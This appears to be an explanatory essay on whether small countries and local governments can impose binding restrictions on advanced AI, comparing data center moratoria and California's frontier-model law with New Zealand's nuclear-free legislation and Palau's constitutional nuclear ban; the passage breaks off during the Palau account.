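# Can Small States and Local Governments Impose Binding Restrictions on Advanced AI?

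## What would a binding restriction on AI be, and where could a small government apply one?

Restrictions on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are laws that limit who may build, sell or use the most capable AI systems, and where. The laws of the United States, China and the European Union get most of the attention, but smaller governments have started to write their own. In June 2026 Seattle stopped taking permit applications for large data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI. California's attorney general can sue an AI developer that breaks its own published safety plan. In New Zealand, parties argued over data centers and an AI regulator during the 2026 election campaign.

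The companies that build the strongest AI systems are outside most of these governments' jurisdiction, and a city council or a small country's parliament can restrict only what happens inside its own borders. Governments without nuclear weapons faced the same problem from the 1970s on, when they made rules against other countries' weapons on their territory, with very mixed results.

A small state here is a sovereign country with no leading AI company and too little market or military weight to impose terms on a great power. A local jurisdiction is any government below the national level, from a town to a US state. California counts as a local jurisdiction even though its economy is larger than nearly every country's.

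### Frontier models and the countries that build them

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Computers adjust the weights during training until the program does its tasks well, and the developer then runs the finished model to answer users. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, but many are much less capable than the best ones of their time, which are called frontier models. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models.

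A court cannot easily measure "most capable", so legislators set thresholds based on the number of operations used in training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on AI developers, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many. Thirty thousand such chips would need a little under six weeks, which is why training happens in large data centers. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk" (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

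Computation is an imperfect proxy for capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer weights than xAI's Grok 4 but does about as well on several tests. California's legislators seem to have expected this kind of problem, since they told a state department to review the definition every year.

Very few countries have a frontier developer. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, with one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. These counts overstate how widely frontier development is spread, because "notable" is a broader category than "frontier". Epoch AI, the research group that keeps the underlying list, also includes models for their historical significance or citations. Schwab and colleagues applied California's 10^26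 threshold to outside estimates of training computation and found no developer above it headquartered in any of the twenty jurisdictions they mapped. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both fall below it. Since France and Canada host no frontier developer, a country of five million people is unlikely to host one.

New Zealand is one such country. It was the only member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, without a national AI strategy until July 2025, when its Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) published *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The ministry chose adopting AI over developing large general models, for economic reasons. Building such a model often costs hundreds of millions of dollars and requires data on a global scale, most of which large technology companies control. Officials thought New Zealand would do better to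 adapt other people's models to its farms, clinics and schools.

The ministry promised a light touch on regulation. Existing privacy, consumer and human rights law would cover AI, with amendments as needed, and the companion guidance for businesses is voluntary, according to *New Zealand created its AI Strategy and Guidance products*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. The government chose this approach. David Seymour, who leads the ACT party, said in the 2026 campaign that the country "certainly could" regulate AI in its own context, but that its best option was to be a "fast follower" while others settled the debate. The Otago Daily Times, which reported the interview in *AI enters election campaign arena*, considered his more controversial claim to be that New Zealand cannot realistically influence how anyone regulates the industry. That claim is separate from the first, since a government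 can have every right to make a rule at home and still doubt that the rule will change anything abroad.

### Rules that bind and resolutions that urge

A binding restriction is a legal rule that, if broken, leads to a penalty or to the refusal of a permit or entry. A declaratory resolution is a formal statement in which a council or parliament urges action without binding anyone outside itself. The two are easily confused because both are passed by a vote and both may contain the word "moratorium", a ban for a fixed period, usually while officials write permanent rules.

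Seattle's city council voted 9–0 on June 9, 2026, to pass a moratorium on data centers, according to the City of Seattle's legislative record. *Ordinance 127447* (2026) bars anyone from applying to build a new data center with a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes, roughly the average draw of 16,000 American homes, for 365 days. It also bars city staff from accepting, processing or approving such applications during that time. The moratorium is binding because companies cannot get a permit even if they disagree with the council's reasons.

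*On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a resolution adopted on June 10 by the Common Council of Bloomington, Indiana, cites warnings that AI could cause human extinction. It urges federal representatives to impose a moratorium on developing artificial general intelligence, a system that would match and then surpass people in every kind of thinking, unless there is a guarantee against extinction. The resolution places no legal restrictions on AI companies. It only requires the city clerk to send copies to the state legislature, the governor, Indiana's members of Congress and the president. It may still be useful, since the councillors were trying to persuade people who do have the power to restrict AI, and they invited other local governments to join them.

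A measure's subject does not determine whether it is binding. *Resolution Urging Administration to Implement a Moratorium on Data Centers* (Whitaker, 2026), a draft sent to Detroit's council, covers the same subject as Seattle's ordinance, but by passing it the council would only have asked the city's executive to act.

### Four stages at which a government could act

A government can try to restrict AI at the data center where a model trains or runs, at the company that trains it, at the service that residents use, or in its own offices. Chips are another possible stage, but a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones, so hardly any small government could restrict AI there. The legal tools differ considerably between stages.

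| Stage | Legal power | Who must obey | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | Land-use and building law; general power to protect health and safety | The company that builds or runs the site | No permit; fines or closure for a site that goes ahead anyway |
| Developer | Law on companies that do business in the territory | The company that trains the model | A civil penalty, if the government can collect it |
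| Service to residents | Consumer, privacy and communications law | The provider and businesses that use its model; network operators or app stores, if the government orders a block | A fine, or an order to withdraw or block the service |
| Government's own use | Authority over staff, budgets and contracts | Officials and contractors | Discipline, or loss of the contract |

Local governments are best placed to restrict data centers, because they already have the authority to do so. A data center ordinance drafted for the City of Savannah, Georgia, relies on the city's authority over land use and its "police power", the American term for a government's general authority to protect public health and safety. Relying on such authority also shapes what the rules cover. Seattle's council justified its data center moratorium by citing electricity, water, noise and heat. It defined a data center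 by its equipment and capacity, so the ordinance treats a hall that trains a frontier model the same as one that stores bank records.

New Zealand's parties have proposed restrictions at this stage too. The Green Party wants a one-year moratorium on data centers. Otago Daily Times' *Labour pledges online safety regulator, rules for data centres* describes a milder Labour Party plan that would require operators to secure their own renewable electricity and pay for their own grid connections. Either policy would bind whoever builds in New Zealand, but not the operators of the 5,427 data centers that Stanford HAI counts in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

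Rules on developers apply more directly to the model itself. The California act requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general may bring a case.

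California can do this partly because several of these companies have their headquarters there. The act is still subject to preemption, in which the law of a higher level of government displaces state or local law. It gives way to federal law, and it overrides any city or county rule from 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco therefore cannot write a stricter version for the AI companies based there, though the clause does not stop it from refusing them a data center.

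A government with no advanced AI companies in its territory has to rely on extraterritorial effect, the influence of a law on conduct outside the territory of the government that made it. New Zealand's parliament could copy California's act word for word, but it would still need a way to make a company in San Francisco pay a fine.

Much of the law that applies at the service stage is old and was not written for AI. In November 2026 New Zealand's Commerce Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, issued guidance on how the Fair Trading Act and the Commerce Act, both from 1986, apply to businesses that use AI. Xinhua's *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses* (2026) reports that the commission's deputy chair, Anne Callinan, said it was concerned with the effect on consumers and markets and was not regulating the technology itself. So a shop is liable if its chatbot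 misleads customers, just as it would be if a person did. This rule is binding, but it affects the shop first. To keep a foreign AI service out altogether, a government needs the provider to refuse customers in that country, or network operators and app stores to block the service.

A government's own use of AI is the only stage it can restrict without anyone else's cooperation, because it employs the staff and signs the contracts. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that Atlanta's council passed a resolution in June 2026 to rein in AI in the city's public communications, after the city's Instagram account showed nonexistent teenagers at a skating rink. Governments do not always use this power. Pennington (2026), in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*, found from documents that the ministry behind New Zealand's strategy gave up work on an AI policy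 in March 2026. That same month it received advice to expand its use of AI "across all common processes", and it never told the staff it had consulted that it had abandoned the policy. Such rules also have limited reach, since a developer is unlikely to change a model because one city's press office stops using it.

### Ships and networks

The natural precedent for all this is the nuclear-free zone, a territory whose government bans nuclear weapons, and sometimes nuclear power or contracts with weapons makers, within it. New Zealand, which closed its ports to nuclear-armed ships, is the best-known case; the Pacific republic of Palau and cities such as Oakland and Kobe made rules of their own. The resemblance to AI lies in who was making law about whom. None of these governments owned a warhead, and none could order an owner to scrap one. The weapons belonged to what one might call the capability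 holder, the state or company that possesses the restricted technology, and all that a government without them could decide was where the holder was unwelcome. A small country that wants to restrict a model from OpenAI or Google stands in much the same position. (Many towns' nuclear-free declarations were of Bloomington's kind and bound nobody.)

The comparison has a weak point, however, because an AI service arrives over a network rather than through a port. A warship needs a berth, and its government normally asks before it comes, so a minister can keep it out by saying no. When a resident uses a model hosted abroad, the question and answer travel as ordinary internet traffic, and nobody asks the government's permission. To keep the service out, the government would have to keep finding and blocking that traffic. The data center is the part of the AI industry most like the ship, since it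 needs a site and a connection to a power grid. But a council that turns one away does not stop its residents from using models that run elsewhere.

How a developer releases a model also affects how a government can restrict it. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's count, 45 were released through an API, which lets customers send requests to the developer's own servers. The provider knows roughly where its customers are and can cut off a country if a law or a fine gives it reason to. The next largest group had open weights and no restrictions, so anyone may download, change and share them. Once residents have such a model on their own machines, no provider can switch it off, and a government that wants to restrict it has to regulate the residents instead.

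## How did New Zealand enforce a nuclear ban its ally rejected, and what did it cost?

New Zealand closed its ports to warships from the United States, which had promised to help defend it. In the 1951 ANZUS treaty, Australia, New Zealand and the United States each recognised that an armed attack on any of them in the Pacific would endanger its own safety, and undertook to act against the danger. American officials considered port visits part of the agreement. According to The Spinoff's *‘Turd in a punchbowl’* (2024), Richard Armitage, a Pacific specialist in the Reagan administration, told David Lange, then deputy leader of the opposition Labour Party, in 1982 that the alliance would be meaningless if its members could not exercise in one another's waters.

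Lange's Labour Party won the July 1984 election on a platform that included making the country a nuclear weapon-free zone. Many New Zealanders, perhaps most, wanted to keep both the ban and the treaty, according to *United States and New Zealand* in Te Ara, the country's official online encyclopedia. The obstacle was an American policy called "neither confirm nor deny", under which US officials refuse to say whether a particular ship or aircraft carries nuclear weapons. Secretary of State George Shultz defended the policy in June 1986. He said that if the United States made an exception for New Zealand, it would have to make one for other countries, and that if they copied the ban, the West could no longer deter the Soviet Union in the same way (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The main worry was Japan, a far more important ally with strong anti-nuclear feeling.

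### The refusal of the USS Buchanan

In late 1984 the United States asked to send the USS Buchanan, a guided-missile destroyer in service since 1962, to New Zealand. *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*, a page on the Ministry for Culture and Heritage's NZHistory site, describes the request as a test of the new government's resolve. The ship was old and unlikely to be nuclear-armed, and the Americans thought New Zealand might accept it without much fuss.

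New Zealand's officials advised that the Buchanan was "most unlikely" to be carrying nuclear weapons. Lange was travelling in Tokelau, a remote group of Pacific islands, so the decision fell to his deputy, Geoffrey Palmer. People who recalled the episode told the NZ Herald that Lange had been secretly working with the US Embassy on a way round the problem, and that the plan collapsed because nobody could reach him. Palmer told The Spinoff that he found the advice "inherently ambiguous" because it still rested on the American refusal to confirm or deny the presence of nuclear weapons, and that approving the visit would have caused an uproar. The government refused the visit on February 4, 1985.

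Lange had hoped the Americans would offer a less ambiguous ship. He recalled that whatever the Buchanan carried, people would have seen its arrival as a surrender. So the government turned away a ship that its own advisers thought probably complied with the policy, a direct result of enforcing the ban against a country that would not disclose what its ships carried. Lange insisted that he was excluding only ships that were nuclear-powered or nuclear-armed. The Los Angeles Times (1985) pointed out that week that in practice the ban would keep out every American ship capable of carrying nuclear weapons, whether or not it had any aboard.

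### How the 1987 Act works

The Buchanan refusal was a government decision with no special statute behind it. Parliament put the policy into law more than two years later, on June 8, 1987. The *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987* (New Zealand Legislation, 1987) creates a zone that covers the country's land, its inland and internal waters (including harbors), its territorial sea (which extends 12 nautical miles from the coast), and the airspace above them.

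Some of the Act is ordinary criminal law. Section 5 forbids citizens and residents to make, acquire, possess or control a nuclear explosive device inside the zone, or to help anyone else do so. Sections 6 and 7 forbid anyone to station or test such a device there. Section 14 sets a maximum sentence of ten years in prison for breaking these rules or the Act's ban on biological weapons.

Those penalties are of little use against a foreign navy. Section 13 preserves the immunities that warships and their crews have under international law, so a New Zealand court could not simply jail a visiting captain. The drafters dealt with ships through entry instead:

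1. A foreign government asks permission for a warship to visit.
2. Under section 9, the prime minister considers the relevant information and advice, including advice on the country's strategic and security interests.
3. The prime minister may approve the visit only if "satisfied" that the ship will not be carrying a nuclear explosive device when it enters internal waters.
4. If the prime minister is not satisfied, the ship stays out.

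The third step lets the ban work without American cooperation. The United States does not have to declare anything, and New Zealand does not have to search a ship or prove that it is carrying nuclear weapons, because a ship can be refused if there is doubt. A law that banned only ships *known* to carry nuclear weapons would have had almost no effect, because the Americans would have kept silent and every ship would have come in.

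Section 10 applies the same test to foreign military aircraft that land in New Zealand, but lets the prime minister approve a whole category for a set period. It mentions aircraft that support research in Antarctica. In November 2024, officials asked the prime minister to approve certain categories for all of 2025, according to a briefing released by the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (2025).

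Section 11 is simpler because it bars any ship that relies wholly or partly on nuclear power from internal waters and gives the prime minister no discretion to let one in. This is easy to enforce because a ship's type of engine is public knowledge, whereas what weapons it carries is secret. Similarly, a council can establish how much electricity a proposed data center would draw, but finding out what a model inside it can do is much harder, and the developer may be the only one that knows. The New Zealand approach to secret information would be to refuse permission until an official was satisfied, so the government would need enough evidence of its own before it could approve anything.

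Since 1985, New Zealand's officials have had to gather evidence on whether visiting ships carry nuclear weapons. A newspaper from that year, held in the Papers Past archive, described a report arguing that experienced service personnel could estimate whether a ship was nuclear-armed from its class, its route and the alert status of American forces in the region. The US Navy's loading policy was secret, but the report's conclusions required only public knowledge.

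The visit of the USS Blue Ridge in May 2025 shows how the procedure works now. When a member of the public asked why the government had not requested verification that the ship carried no nuclear weapons, the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (2025) replied that the law did not require it to, and that officials make an independent assessment from a range of sources. The American embassy's request for the visit came with a public fact sheet listing the ship's boilers and steam turbine and, as armament, four light gun mounts. This showed that the ship was not nuclear-powered and was strong evidence that it carried no nuclear weapons, although the Americans made no statement about them.

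The arrangement makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the law is being followed. The ministry withheld parts of the American request on security and confidentiality grounds, and the government published no advice on the Blue Ridge's nuclear capability. Section 14 also sets no criminal penalty for a prime minister who wrongly approves a ship. Voters have to trust that the prime minister was properly "satisfied" before approving one. That was easier in 2025 than in 1985, more because of changes in the US Navy than in New Zealand.

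### Weapons the Act could not reach

The Act's restrictions on ships apply only once they enter a harbor, because Section 12 preserves innocent passage, the right of any ship under international law to cross another country's territorial sea peacefully. An American destroyer carrying nuclear weapons could therefore pass within sight of Wellington, inside the nuclear-free zone, without breaking New Zealand law. *The Value of National Nuclear Free Law*, from the Disarmament and Security Centre, which supports the ban, suggests that such a law could cover a country's whole exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from the coast, with surveillance to enforce it. New Zealand, whose navy had four frigates, would have struggled to do that.

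The Act has even less effect abroad. Outside the zone, it forbids only the government's servants and agents from making or controlling nuclear weapons. It did not reduce any country's arsenal, and France kept testing nuclear weapons in the South Pacific until 1996.

New Zealand's neighbors did not collectively impose the port ban either. The South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty of August 1985, which is attached to the Act as a schedule, bans stationing and testing nuclear weapons but lets each country decide whether foreign ships may visit.

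More recently, New Zealand joined Project Overmatch, a US Navy program to link forces through shared data. American officials have talked about growing connections between such systems and those that command nuclear weapons. The public broadcaster RNZ (2025) reported that New Zealand's defence ministry called any such links a matter for the United States, and that the defence force said it was not involved in nuclear command and control. The Act's weapons sections cover explosive devices and its propulsion section covers ships' engines, so a data link is hard to fit under any of them. A law written to keep objects out of ports can therefore stay fully in force while military cooperation shifts to activities it does not cover.

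### The price in defence and intelligence

Within days of the Buchanan decision, Washington cut its visible intelligence and military ties with New Zealand and downgraded political and diplomatic exchanges, according to NZHistory. The United States and Australia also cancelled an ANZUS naval exercise planned for the following month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Zealand Warns U.S. of Peril to ANZUS Ties*. Some intelligence ties continued, since New Zealand stayed in Five Eyes, through which it shares intercepted communications with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

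The White House's *United States Policy Toward the New Zealand Government* (1985), a secret memorandum of February 25, later declassified, explains the cuts. It treated the refusal as a direct challenge to a global policy and said the refusal encouraged the Soviet Union to wait for anti-nuclear groups to succeed elsewhere instead of negotiating. According to the memorandum, New Zealand could not "enjoy the benefits of a good ally" without the responsibilities, so the United States would curtail military ties until New Zealand changed its policy.

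New Zealand did not change its policy. In October 1985, the National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on the New Zealand Port Access Issue*, a directive recording President Reagan's decisions, left the cuts in place and ended New Zealand's treatment as a very close ally when it bought American military equipment. The directive also required officials to recommend possible further action if New Zealand enacted a port ban in a way that did more harm to American interests.

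The United States imposed its heaviest formal penalty before New Zealand's ban became law. After talks in San Francisco in August 1986, Shultz and the Australian foreign minister, Bill Hayden, announced that the United States was suspending its security obligations to New Zealand "pending adequate corrective measures". NZPA's *U.S. suspends treaty tie*, a New Zealand news agency report, described an alliance that survived in name but had split in two, with Australia keeping defence ties with both other members. Australia sided firmly with the United States, and that December Hayden warned New Zealand not to expect his country to fill the gap, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

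By the time Parliament passed the Act, the United States had already imposed most of the penalties it was willing to impose, and turning the policy into law brought few further penalties. The law did make the policy much harder to abandon, because a future government would have to publicly persuade Parliament to repeal it.

From then on New Zealand was officially a friend and not an ally, and any military cooperation needed a special waiver from the US government. How much this hurt its armed forces is difficult to establish. *Dealing with Wayward New Zealand*, published around the start of the 1990s by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that New Zealand's military capability had fallen because it could not replace the lost intelligence or the chance to train with advanced American forces. Heritage wanted the suspension to continue, so it had a reason to describe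 it as effective. But critics inside New Zealand made the same complaint about training, and it is plausible because small forces learn a lot from exercising with large ones and New Zealand had no other partner like the US Navy.

### No trade sanctions, but fewer favors

New Zealand depended on farm exports, which made it vulnerable to economic retaliation. Several members of Congress called for sanctions. In December 1986 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said his government should reconsider New Zealand's "most-favoured nation" status, which gave its goods the best available tariff rates, so that other countries would see the cost of a port ban. *Trade penalty not planned by U.S* (The Press, 1986) reported that the American ambassador, Paul Cleveland, called this Lehman's "personal view" and said the administration planned no punitive economic action.

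That matched the secret policy. The February 1985 memorandum instructed the U.S. government not to impose sanctions over ship visits, or even appear to, but said New Zealand could no longer expect the special economic treatment it might have enjoyed as a closer ally.

Trade in fact grew. New Zealand's exports to the United States ran at more than US$1 billion a year in the first nine months of 1985, up 15 percent, according to an American bank economist whom The Press' *N.Z.-U.S. trade has grown despite row* (1986) quoted. Official statistics published by Te Ara cover the whole life of the Labour government:

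| Year | Share of New Zealand's exports going to the US | Share of New Zealand's imports coming from the US |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 12.7% | 15.0% |
| 1985 | 14.5% | 16.6% |
| 1986 | 15.3% | 17.4% |
| 1987 | 16.1% | 16.0% |
| 1988 | 14.5% | 15.8% |
| 1989 | 13.3% | 16.6% |
| 1990 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The export share peaked in the year the Act passed. It fell to 9.1 percent in 1996, when the dispute was cooling, and was back above 15 percent by 2002. It seems to have followed markets and exchange rates much more than diplomacy. These figures rule out a large trade penalty, but they don't measure how much New Zealand would have sold if it had stayed on good terms with the United States.

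The best candidate for a hidden penalty is the loss of a trade protection for New Zealand lamb. American producers had long wanted extra duties on the lamb, arguing that New Zealand's government subsidised its farmers. But a rule called the "injury test" required them to prove that the imports were harming them, and in 1984 they failed to do so. The United States withdrew the test from April 1, 1985, eight weeks after the Buchanan refusal, and an American meat company immediately filed a new petition. Nevill's *U.S. meat works tries for clamp on lamb* reported that New Zealand's trade minister had flown to Washington to ask for more time and come home without it.

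The official reason was that New Zealand had not yet phased out its farm subsidies, as an international trade code required. This was true, and Papers Past's *U.S. duty on N.Z. lamb* reports that the United States had announced the April deadline beforehand. A preliminary duty followed in 1985, and a later report, Papers Past's *‘We know that N.Z. doesn’t subsidise’*, put the rate at 20 percent. *U.S. Imports of Lamb Meat* (Ludwick, Steller and colleagues, 1990), a report for the US International Trade Commission, valued New Zealand's lamb sales to the United States at $14.6 million in 1986, $9.2 million in 1987 and $15.4 million in 1989.

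This looks more like a lost favor than a sanction. A close ally might have got its extension, and the administration had already hinted that it might not make much effort when New Zealand asked to renew its trade concessions. *P.M. gives little weight to A.N.Z.U.S. decision* (The Press, 1986) reports a complaint that year by Jim Bolger of the opposition National Party that the ambassador in Washington could no longer reach senior officials to ask for help on trade. But the lamb trade was small, earning New Zealand about NZ$33 million a year in the mid-1980s, compared with NZ$650 million from beef sales to the United States.

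New Zealand could not have guaranteed this outcome. The Reagan administration chose to keep defence and trade separate, against its own Navy secretary's advice. Other administrations have been more willing to use trade pressure, including over digital rules.

### How relations recovered

The dispute persisted because three positions were incompatible, as an essay in Reviews in History explains: New Zealand would not admit nuclear weapons, it wanted to stay in ANZUS, and the United States would not say which ships carried them. A change outside the dispute eventually made visits possible again. In September 1991, as the Cold War ended, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would remove tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind intended for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines.

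After that, American officials could still "neither confirm nor deny" that a particular destroyer carried nuclear weapons, but a New Zealand prime minister could be satisfied that it didn't because the general policy was public. The Buchanan, refused entry in 1985, would probably have passed the same test by 1993.

Relations recovered slowly. In August 2005 the United States let New Zealand take part in a joint military exercise after what the news agency AFP called a 20-year freeze, but would not say whether this signalled a change of policy, according to DefenceTalk's *US Signals Thaw In 20-Year Military Standoff With New Zealand* (2005). In November 2010 the two governments signed the Wellington Declaration, setting up a "strategic partnership", and in June 2012 the Washington Declaration extended it to regular defence talks and cooperation. Later that year Leon Panetta, the US defense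 secretary, visited New Zealand and eased the ban on New Zealand warships entering American military bases. John Key, the conservative prime minister, made clear during the visit that he would not reopen the nuclear-free law, according to the Nautilus Institute, a security research group.

In November 2016 the destroyer USS Sampson became the first American warship to visit New Zealand in more than 30 years. It came for the New Zealand navy's 75th anniversary and helped with relief work after an earthquake cut off the town of Kaikōura. Key had approved the visit under section 9, the provision the Americans had fought hard to prevent.

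New Zealand made almost no legal concessions. The National Party accepted the nuclear-free policy before the 1990 election. It later considered lifting the ban on nuclear-powered ships to please Washington, but dropped the idea after reports recommending it in 1992 and 2004 drew strong public criticism. All of the US Navy's aircraft carriers and submarines run on nuclear power, so section 11 still keeps them out. Any concessions were in how officials apply the law. They assess ships quietly, keep American paperwork confidential and do not ask the embassy awkward questions.

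American practice changed more than New Zealand's policy did. The United States kept its formal secrecy about individual ships, and neither declaration restored the security guarantee. But in 1985 the White House had said that the cuts in military cooperation would last until New Zealand changed its policy, and the United States resumed most of that cooperation without such a change. New Zealand does not deserve credit for the 1991 decision, which was about the Soviet Union. Its achievement was keeping its rule in place until the United States had no strong reason left to object.

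### A bearable price or a free ride?

Te Ara reports that supporters think the ban was worthwhile because it gave New Zealand an independent foreign policy, a distinctive international profile and more freedom to decide whether to join American military actions. The ban mostly hurt the armed forces and diplomats, and had little effect on exporters. The law has lasted. Under the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's guidelines for embassies, *Diplomatic Clearances For Aircraft and Vessels* (2026), officials will still assess the nuclear capabilities of any military vessel that a foreign government asks to send.

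Critics answer that New Zealand could hold to its principles because other countries kept the region safe. In a speech in Hawaii, Shultz said that New Zealand had "walked off the job" of common defence (Los Angeles Times, *Shultz Scolds New Zealand on Nuclear Ban*). Lange rejected the accusation, pointing to New Zealand's cooperation with Australia and its growing exercises with small Pacific island states, which he said was the work New Zealand did best (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. to End Defense of N. Zealand*).

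Shultz described access for ships and aircraft as New Zealand's principal contribution to ANZUS. Yet a US Defense Department official, quoted in a report in Papers Past, said that the United States did not need New Zealand's frigates or port visits to the remote country for its own security, and wanted to remind allies that "a treaty is a treaty". If so, the ban weakened the alliance little militarily, and the Americans were mainly defending the principle that allies do not choose which obligations to honor.

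I don't think that fully answers the critics, though.

New Zealand lost the American guarantee when nobody was threatening to attack it, so the guarantee's value went untested. The nearest substitute was Australia, which still had treaty obligations to both New Zealand and the United States. *New Zealand paying for nuclear ban*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, found that defence relations between New Zealand and Australia had improved after the ban, so Australia plausibly bore part of the burden of a policy it disagreed with. A small state with a hostile neighbor, or without an ally like Australia nearby, would have taken a much greater risk by passing the same law.

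New Zealand has since moved closer to the United States and is spending more on defence, but it has left the 1987 Act unchanged. Greenpeace, which opposes the shift, cites NZ$12 billion of new defence spending over four years and ministers' talk of "enhancing" the ANZUS alliance.

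## Why did nuclear bans in Palau and Oakland fail while Kobe's lasted for decades?

New Zealand could withstand American displeasure partly because no higher government could repeal its law and partly because its farmers kept selling to American customers. Other places that banned nuclear weapons in the same period did not have both advantages. Palau, a Pacific island group of about 15,000 people, put its ban in its constitution but relied on American money, and its voters gave in after more than a decade. Oakland, California, passed one of the broadest bans in the United States, and a federal court struck it down within eighteen months. Kobe, a Japanese port city, adopted a much simpler rule in 1975, and no American warship docked there for the next fifty years.

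### How Palau wrote its ban

Palau was not yet a sovereign state when it banned nuclear weapons. After the Second World War the United Nations had put it under the trusteeship of the United States, which ran its affairs and was supposed to prepare it for self-government. In January 1979 an elected convention met to draft a constitution. Article XIII, section 6 forbids using, testing, storing or disposing of nuclear, chemical, gas or biological weapons, nuclear power plants or their waste anywhere in Palau without approval by three-quarters of the votes cast in a referendum on that specific question. Article II, section 3 sets the same threshold for any treaty that would allow such weapons.

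On March 22, while the convention was still sitting, the American negotiator, Ambassador Peter Rosenblatt, cabled that the draft clause might keep American warships and aircraft from crossing Palau in peace or war. He urged the delegates to drop it, but they kept it and only then added the matching clause on treaties.

Palau's voters kept strict nuclear clauses in their constitution through three votes. In July 1979, 92 percent approved the constitution. The legislature, worried about its negotiations with Washington, cancelled the result and set up a commission that rewrote the nuclear clauses to let American ships through. Only 31 percent voted for the rewritten version in October. The original text went back to the voters almost unchanged in July 1980, won 78 percent and took effect on January 1, 1981. This account comes from a 1986 opinion by Chief Justice Mamoru Nakamura of Palau's Supreme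 Court, which Simon (1986), one of the lawyers in the case, forwarded to the United Nations in *Communication from Ms. Anne E. Simon, Staff Attorney, Center for Constitutional Rights*.

### The Compact and the votes that fell short

Palau's leaders were meanwhile negotiating a Compact of Free Association, under which Palau would govern itself and the United States would provide defense and aid. The Christian Science Monitor's *Palau Islanders Vote an End To Last UN Trust Territory* put the aid at about $450 million, or roughly $30,000 per resident. In return, the United States would get access to land for military use.

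In Section 324 of the Compact, the United States promised not to use, test, store or dispose of nuclear weapons in Palau, but it also gained the right to operate nuclear-capable and nuclear-powered ships and aircraft there "without either confirming or denying" whether they carried such weapons. The same policy had blocked the USS Buchanan's visit to New Zealand.

A majority of voters supported the Compact every time, but never as many as three-quarters. The counts and dates below come from GAO (1989), the auditing agency of the US Congress, except the date of the second vote, which comes from the court's opinion (GAO gives July 4). Shares are percentages of the combined votes for and against.

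| Date of vote | In favor | Against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 10, 1983 | 4,452 | 2,715 | 62.1% |
| September 4, 1984 | 4,290 | 2,103 | 67.1% |
| February 21, 1986 | 5,079 | 1,957 | 72.2% |
| December 2, 1986 | 5,789 | 2,986 | 66.0% |
| June 30, 1987 | 5,574 | 2,673 | 67.6% |

In February 1986 the Compact fell 198 votes short of the 75 percent it needed. President Lazarus Salii certified it as approved anyway. Yutaka Gibbons, one of Palau's two paramount chiefs, and three other Palauans sued.

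In *Gibbons v. Salii* the government argued that a ship passing through with missiles on board was neither "using" nor "storing" them in Palau, so the Compact needed only a simple majority. The court's Appellate Division rejected this on September 17, 1986. Both words can be read narrowly or broadly, so the judges looked at what Palauans had thought they were voting on. They concluded from the American cable, the failed rewrite and the three referendums that everyone had understood the dispute to be about transit. Nakamura wrote that "too much has happened" for the government to claim otherwise.

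The court therefore read the four verbs as a general ban on bringing nuclear substances into Palau. A ship running on a reactor was "using" a nuclear power plant, and a ship carrying a nuclear missile was both using and storing a weapon. Any agreement to allow this needed 75 percent of the vote on a specific question. The February ballot had not included that question, and the Compact had also received less than 75 percent of the vote.

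Palau's constitution preserves innocent passage, and the court said that whatever rights American ships had to cross Palau's waters under international law did not depend on Palau's consent. The nuclear clauses applied only to what Palau's own government did or agreed to. Even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would not have stopped a destroyer from crossing Palau's waters, though it would have denied the United States the broader operating rights it wanted, which only Palau could grant.

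### How money wore the ban down

Palauans were divided over the ban, so it is too simple to say that the United States bought them out of it. In a separate question in the 1983 referendum, 53 percent of voters accepted the Compact's provisions on harmful substances. A narrow majority was therefore willing to make an exception within a few years of the constitutional votes, and the ban survived because the drafters had let a minority of just over a quarter block one. Not all of the Compact's opponents were defending the nuclear clauses. Eight anti-Compact legislators told GAO that they objected to the amount of money, how the Salii administration had committed it, and the compensation for land, and that they could support a more generous agreement.

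Financial pressure on Palau was strongest in 1987. President Salii expected the government to be about $5 million short that fiscal year without Compact funds. It deferred a fifth of its employees' pay, and from April it asked families to bring hospital patients their meals. The Bank of Hawaii would not lend to Palau until the Compact took effect. The US Interior Department refused extra money, saying it had warned Palau since 1984 to cut its payroll.

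On June 30 the Compact failed for the fifth time. Three days later the government announced it would furlough more than 900 of its roughly 1,350 executive branch employees from July 8. The schools stayed closed until October. About 500 furloughed workers marched on the legislature and demanded that it either find the money or let voters change the constitution. Within two weeks the legislature passed a bill for a referendum to suspend the nuclear clauses as they applied to the Compact. In August, 73 percent voted for the amendment and 73 percent for the Compact.

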